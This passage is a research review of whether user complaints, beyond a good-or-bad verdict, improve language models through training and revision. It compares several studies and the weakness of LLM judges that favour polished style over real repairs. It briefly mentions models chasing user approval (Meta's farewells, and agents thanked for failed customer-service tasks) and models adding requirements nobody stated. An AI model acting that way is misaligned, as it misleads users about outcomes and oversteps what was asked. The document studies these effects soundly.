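The researchers noticed the problem with Meta's farewells by reading responses and comparing hearts with a separate helpfulness score. An audit of labels would not have caught it, because users really had given those hearts. Developers who train on users' reactions need at least one measure that doesn't depend on those reactions, such as expert ratings or, for code, tests that run it.

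## Does the content of the feedback improve the model?

An accurate complaint about a response helps a language model repair that response. Two research groups have reached opposite conclusions about whether training on the repaired responses produces a better model, and each has some reason to doubt the other's measurements.

The dispute is about what a user's words add beyond a verdict on whether the response was good or bad. "That fails on empty lists" contains both a verdict (the function is bad) and content (what to fix). A developer can use the verdict alone by discarding the bad response or having a stronger model answer the request again. The content is worth using only if it gives better results than the verdict alone.

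### Training on praised responses

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 responses that users of LMSYS-Chat-1M had praised. The original and trained versions of each model wrote the next response in conversations from OpenAssistant, another public chat collection. An annotator compared 100 pairs of responses for each model without knowing which version wrote each response. The trained version won 69% of the comparisons for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, 81.5% for the one with 2.8 billion and 77% for the one with 7 billion.

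These win rates are weak evidence of the value of praise, because the untrained versions were base models. They had learned to continue text but not to answer requests, so almost any decent chatbot responses would have helped them. To check this, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of random LMSYS conversations. They also took the version trained on praise and trained it further on explicit complaints, using the KTO method. The table shows how often each version beat the base model, according to two reward models and GPT-4.

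| Judge | Random conversations | Praised responses | Praised responses, then complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% | 79% |

By GPT-4's count, training on random conversations produced 25 of the 28 points above the 50% expected from an even contest. All three judges favoured the version trained on praised responses, by 3 to 6 points, so the remaining gap may be real. However, the researchers report no significance test for it, and no human compared the two versions. If the results for the two versions were independent, it would take about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish a 3-point gap from chance. The reward models' judgments are also doubtful here, because Eurus gave the two smaller trained models only 31% and 38% of wins, although the human annotator clearly preferred them.

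Even a real gap might arise because the praised set contains more text from strong models, rather than from users' judgement of individual responses. The log contains 25 models, and users presumably praise the better ones more often.

None of this tests whether the content of feedback improves the model. The method uses praise to select responses, and KTO uses criticism only to label responses as bad, not to teach the model why they were bad.

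### Answering criticised requests again

Liu and colleagues tested the content directly. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write new responses for three training sets of 20,000 conversations each:

- random requests, answered afresh
- requests whose original response drew a complaint, also answered afresh
- requests of the same kind, answered with the original response and the complaint in view.

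They trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on each set five times and had GPT-4 score the resulting models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer, harder requests, of which they used 500.

| Log and model | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, criticised | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, random | WildBench, criticised | WildBench, with complaint |
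|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and left it unchanged in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered the score in all four, by 4 to 20 points, and Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it scored before training.

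Choosing criticised requests instead of random ones didn't help much either. Liu and colleagues say that this improved MT-Bench scores in three of four cases, but their table shows improvements in only two, both with Vicuna. On WildBench, random requests did as well or better, though only the 4.5-point difference for Mistral on WildChat is statistically significant.

The significance tests compare each method with random requests, so they don't directly test the effect of seeing the complaint. They also measure variation between training runs on the same questions, which is a poor guide to how the models would do on other questions, especially since MT-Bench has only 80 questions. The WildBench result is more convincing because the drop appeared in all four cases. Vicuna trained on WildChat also dropped, from 4.8 to 0.1, under WildBench's own scoring instructions.

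Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that training on known failures may help only with easier questions. The second is that WildBench's requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess unstated preferences may follow clear instructions less closely. The second explanation fits the "make it vegan" problem, where a model learns to add requirements that nobody stated.

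A third possibility is that the harm came from the old response rather than the complaint. GPT-4o-mini was given both together, and a model asked to improve a weak draft may keep too much of it. On WildChat, a reward model preferred GPT-4o-mini's responses to the originals 90% of the time when they were written from scratch, but only 46% of the time when they were revisions. The two influences can't be separated in this experiment because GPT-4o-mini was never given the old response without the complaint.

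The reward model also compared fresh and revised responses directly. When it was not given the complaint, it chose the revised response in 19% of cases on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. This may have disadvantaged the revised responses, which were written to satisfy the complaint, but the figures rose only to 48% and 44% when the reward model was given the complaint. On this evidence, a stronger model did about as well without the complaint as with it.

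### Errors planted on purpose

In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that feedback works and that the usual way of measuring it is flawed. They began with 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and responses from OpenAI's o3. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to plant four kinds of error in each response: swapping a cause and its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and so deletes every account. Human annotators checked 64 of the altered responses and found 92% clearly wrong.

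Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then each revised the faulty response twice, once with the complaint and once without. Both revisions started from the same draft, which removes the problem in Liu's comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs, after filtering out those that seemed to reflect one user's taste.

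| | Large model, no complaint | Large model, complaint | Small model, no complaint | Small model, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

The figures for the small model on planted errors come from the paper's main text, but its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The gain is over 30 points either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

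The planted complaints usually contained the correction, as in "You put < instead of >", so it is unsurprising that they helped. On smaller samples, the researchers also tried complaints that identified the problem without giving the fix. These raised the small model's repair rate by about 17 points and the large model's by 6 to 9 points (the paper's tables disagree). Complaints with no detail, such as "Wrong", raised the rates by about 10 and 3 points. Most of the benefit disappears when the complaint contains only a verdict, which is good evidence that the content matters.

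The benefit varies between models, however. In a trial with about 400 planted errors, GPT-OSS-20B fixed 48.5% of them without the complaint and 54.7% with it. It started from about the same level as Qwen but gained only 6 points.

Real complaints raised the small model's repair rate by less than planted ones did. They raised the large model's rate by 19 points, compared with 9 for planted complaints, perhaps because it could fix most planted errors without help. Even with the complaint, both models left more of the real problems unsolved. The planted complaints came from the model that had made the error and knew the answer, and real feedback is often harder to use. Li and colleagues found that simulated feedback was fully usable in 96.7% of tasks and real feedback in 54.0%, even when they matched the tasks by type and by how easily the results could be checked. The gap therefore doesn't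 arise just because real users ask for different things.

### A judge that misses the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions, as earlier studies had done with other judges. For real complaints, it chose the revision written without the complaint 55% of the time with the large model and 52% with the small one. It chose the one written with it 33% and 35% of the time, and the rest were ties.

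This may not be a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the error and the uninformed one may be better written. The researchers therefore looked at just the cases where, by their measure, only the informed revision had fixed the error.

| | Number of cases | Judge chose the informed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.9% |
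| Real complaints, large model | 215 | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 274 | 54% |

The judge could detect such errors. When it compared o3's original response with the copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the correct one 97 to 99% of the time. It did much worse when it compared two complete rewrites.

The cases for the large model are, by construction, ones a strong model overlooked when revising, and a similar model may overlook them again when judging. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs written by Qwen. It chose the repaired response 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. Qwen also did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging its own revisions (67.6% correct against 80.8%).

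The other is style. Revisions written with the complaint more often changed facts or logic or added missing information, while those written without it made relatively more changes to tone and layout. *Judging the Judges* (2026) provides independent evidence that layout sways language models. In 30 pairs that differed only in style, four of five LLM judges almost always preferred the version with headings, bullet points and bold type, and they did so more often than people did.

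Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took the revisions the large model had made without the complaint and revised them a second time, either with the complaint or again without it. Both versions had now been revised twice, but the judge still preferred the one that never used the complaint, by 57% to 29%. In the 123 cases where only the version that used the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 34% of the time.

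The judge doesn't always do this badly: in the trial with GPT-OSS-20B, it chose the only repaired response 95% of the time. The researchers describe that trial as consistent with their other results, but it is evidence against the judge generally missing repairs. The judge seems to do worst when the error is subtle and the competing response is polished, which is still a serious problem for anyone using an LLM judge to compare strong models.

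### How much the reply proves about real complaints

The evidence from planted errors is solid, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each response. Gemini's judgments of whether a revision had fixed the error agreed well with a human check of 94 cases (kappa 0.81). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24 on 63 cases, a sample so small that the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5.

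The two measures also test different things. A planted error has a known correction, while a revision of a real response counts as successful if it addresses what the user said. If a user wrongly insists that a correct date is wrong and the model changes it, the revision counts as successful even though it made the response worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that addressing a real complaint doesn't guarantee a solution, and call the measure an approximation.

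Gemini's mistakes probably favor the informed model, because only that model was given the user's complaint and could easily produce something that looks like a repair. These mistakes may exaggerate the rise from 70% to 89%. Evenly spread mistakes would make the rise look smaller than it was, just as uniform label noise shrinks the gap between good and bad responses. The improvement on real complaints is probably genuine, since planted complaints had a similar effect, but its size is uncertain.

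The judge's figures depend on the same measure. Suppose Gemini wrongly assessed just 10% of revisions in each direction, and the informed revision always fixed whatever the other one did. Then, for the large model, both revisions would have succeeded in about a quarter of the cases where only the informed one seemed to, and the judge could reasonably have chosen either. Even so, the judge would have been right in at most 46% of the cases where only the informed revision did succeed, so this much error wouldn't explain its poor results. But a kappa of 0.24 suggests a higher error rate, which would make the 34% much weaker evidence against the judge.

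The judge also never saw the complaint. If a user objects that a program fails on their computer, a judge that reads only the original request may have no reason to prefer the version that works there. The filter for personal feedback should have removed many such cases, but a simple check would be to repeat the comparison with the complaint included. If the judge then chose the repaired response, it had lacked information; otherwise, the problem would be how it weighs substance against style.

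Liu's reward model was given the complaint in one version of the test, and it still rated informed and fresh responses about equally. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation accounts for this result only if style also influenced the reward model's ratings, which is plausible but untested. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models on the revisions, so they haven't shown that better judges would reverse the WildBench results.

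The groups also used different baselines to judge responses informed by the user's complaint. Don-Yehiya's uninformed model had to repair a faulty draft, while Liu's wrote a new response to the request. Repairing the same draft is a fairer test of what the complaint adds, but starting again is more realistic, because a developer has no reason to keep a bad response from an old model. The groups could both be right, since a complaint can help a model repair a draft but be unnecessary when a stronger model can write a good response from scratch.

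### Measuring results without a judge

The dispute is hard to settle with LLM judges, since their reliability is also in dispute. People find it hard to compare responses too. In a small trial, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that annotators struggled to keep track of details in long responses and often didn't know the subject. Tasks whose results a program can check are a better option.

Kleine Buening's self-distillation method provides some evidence of this kind, because it uses the wording of users' replies and two of its benchmarks have checkable answers. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on random conversations instead of ones selected for feedback, the model lost its 0.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro and got about three fewer questions right on IFEval. These results slightly favour feedback, but the two sets of conversations may differ in other ways, such as topic. The results also don't separate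 the effect of a complaint's content from the effect of its verdict.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used a stricter measure, which was whether the task really succeeded, as recorded by the benchmarks. Small models worked on simulated shopping and customer-service tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to accept. Kongsilp then compared users' reactions with the true outcomes. In the customer-service tasks, where customers couldn't see the outcome, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customers had thanked the model. The experiment tests verdicts from simulated users, not the content of real complaints. But it shows why an experiment to settle whether that content improves the model needs an outcome measure that doesn't come from the user's reply.

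Such an experiment could start with real requests that drew complaints and have checkable answers, such as code that must pass tests. One strong model would write four training responses to each request:

- a fresh response, based only on the request
- a revision of the old response, without the complaint
- a revision after being told only that the old response was bad
- a revision after reading the user's actual complaint.

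Researchers would then train copies of the same model on each set and test them on new requests from other users. The tests must be based only on the request. If the complaint determined what counted as correct, a model would again be rewarded for addressing the feedback, whether or not the user was right. To detect a 5-point difference reliably, the researchers would need roughly 1,500 test requests, or fewer if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. An LLM judge should score the same responses so that researchers can compare its preferences with the test results.

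If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the model trained with users' actual complaints will pass the most tests, but the judge will often fail to detect the improvement. If Liu and colleagues are right that the content is too noisy to help, that model will do no better than the others, even when a program checks the answers. A third possibility is that it will beat both models trained on less informed revisions but only match the one trained on fresh responses. The published results fit this third outcome best. Complaints would then be most useful where a fresh response is likely to repeat the mistake, such as when the user has run the code and seen an error the model couldn't have predicted.
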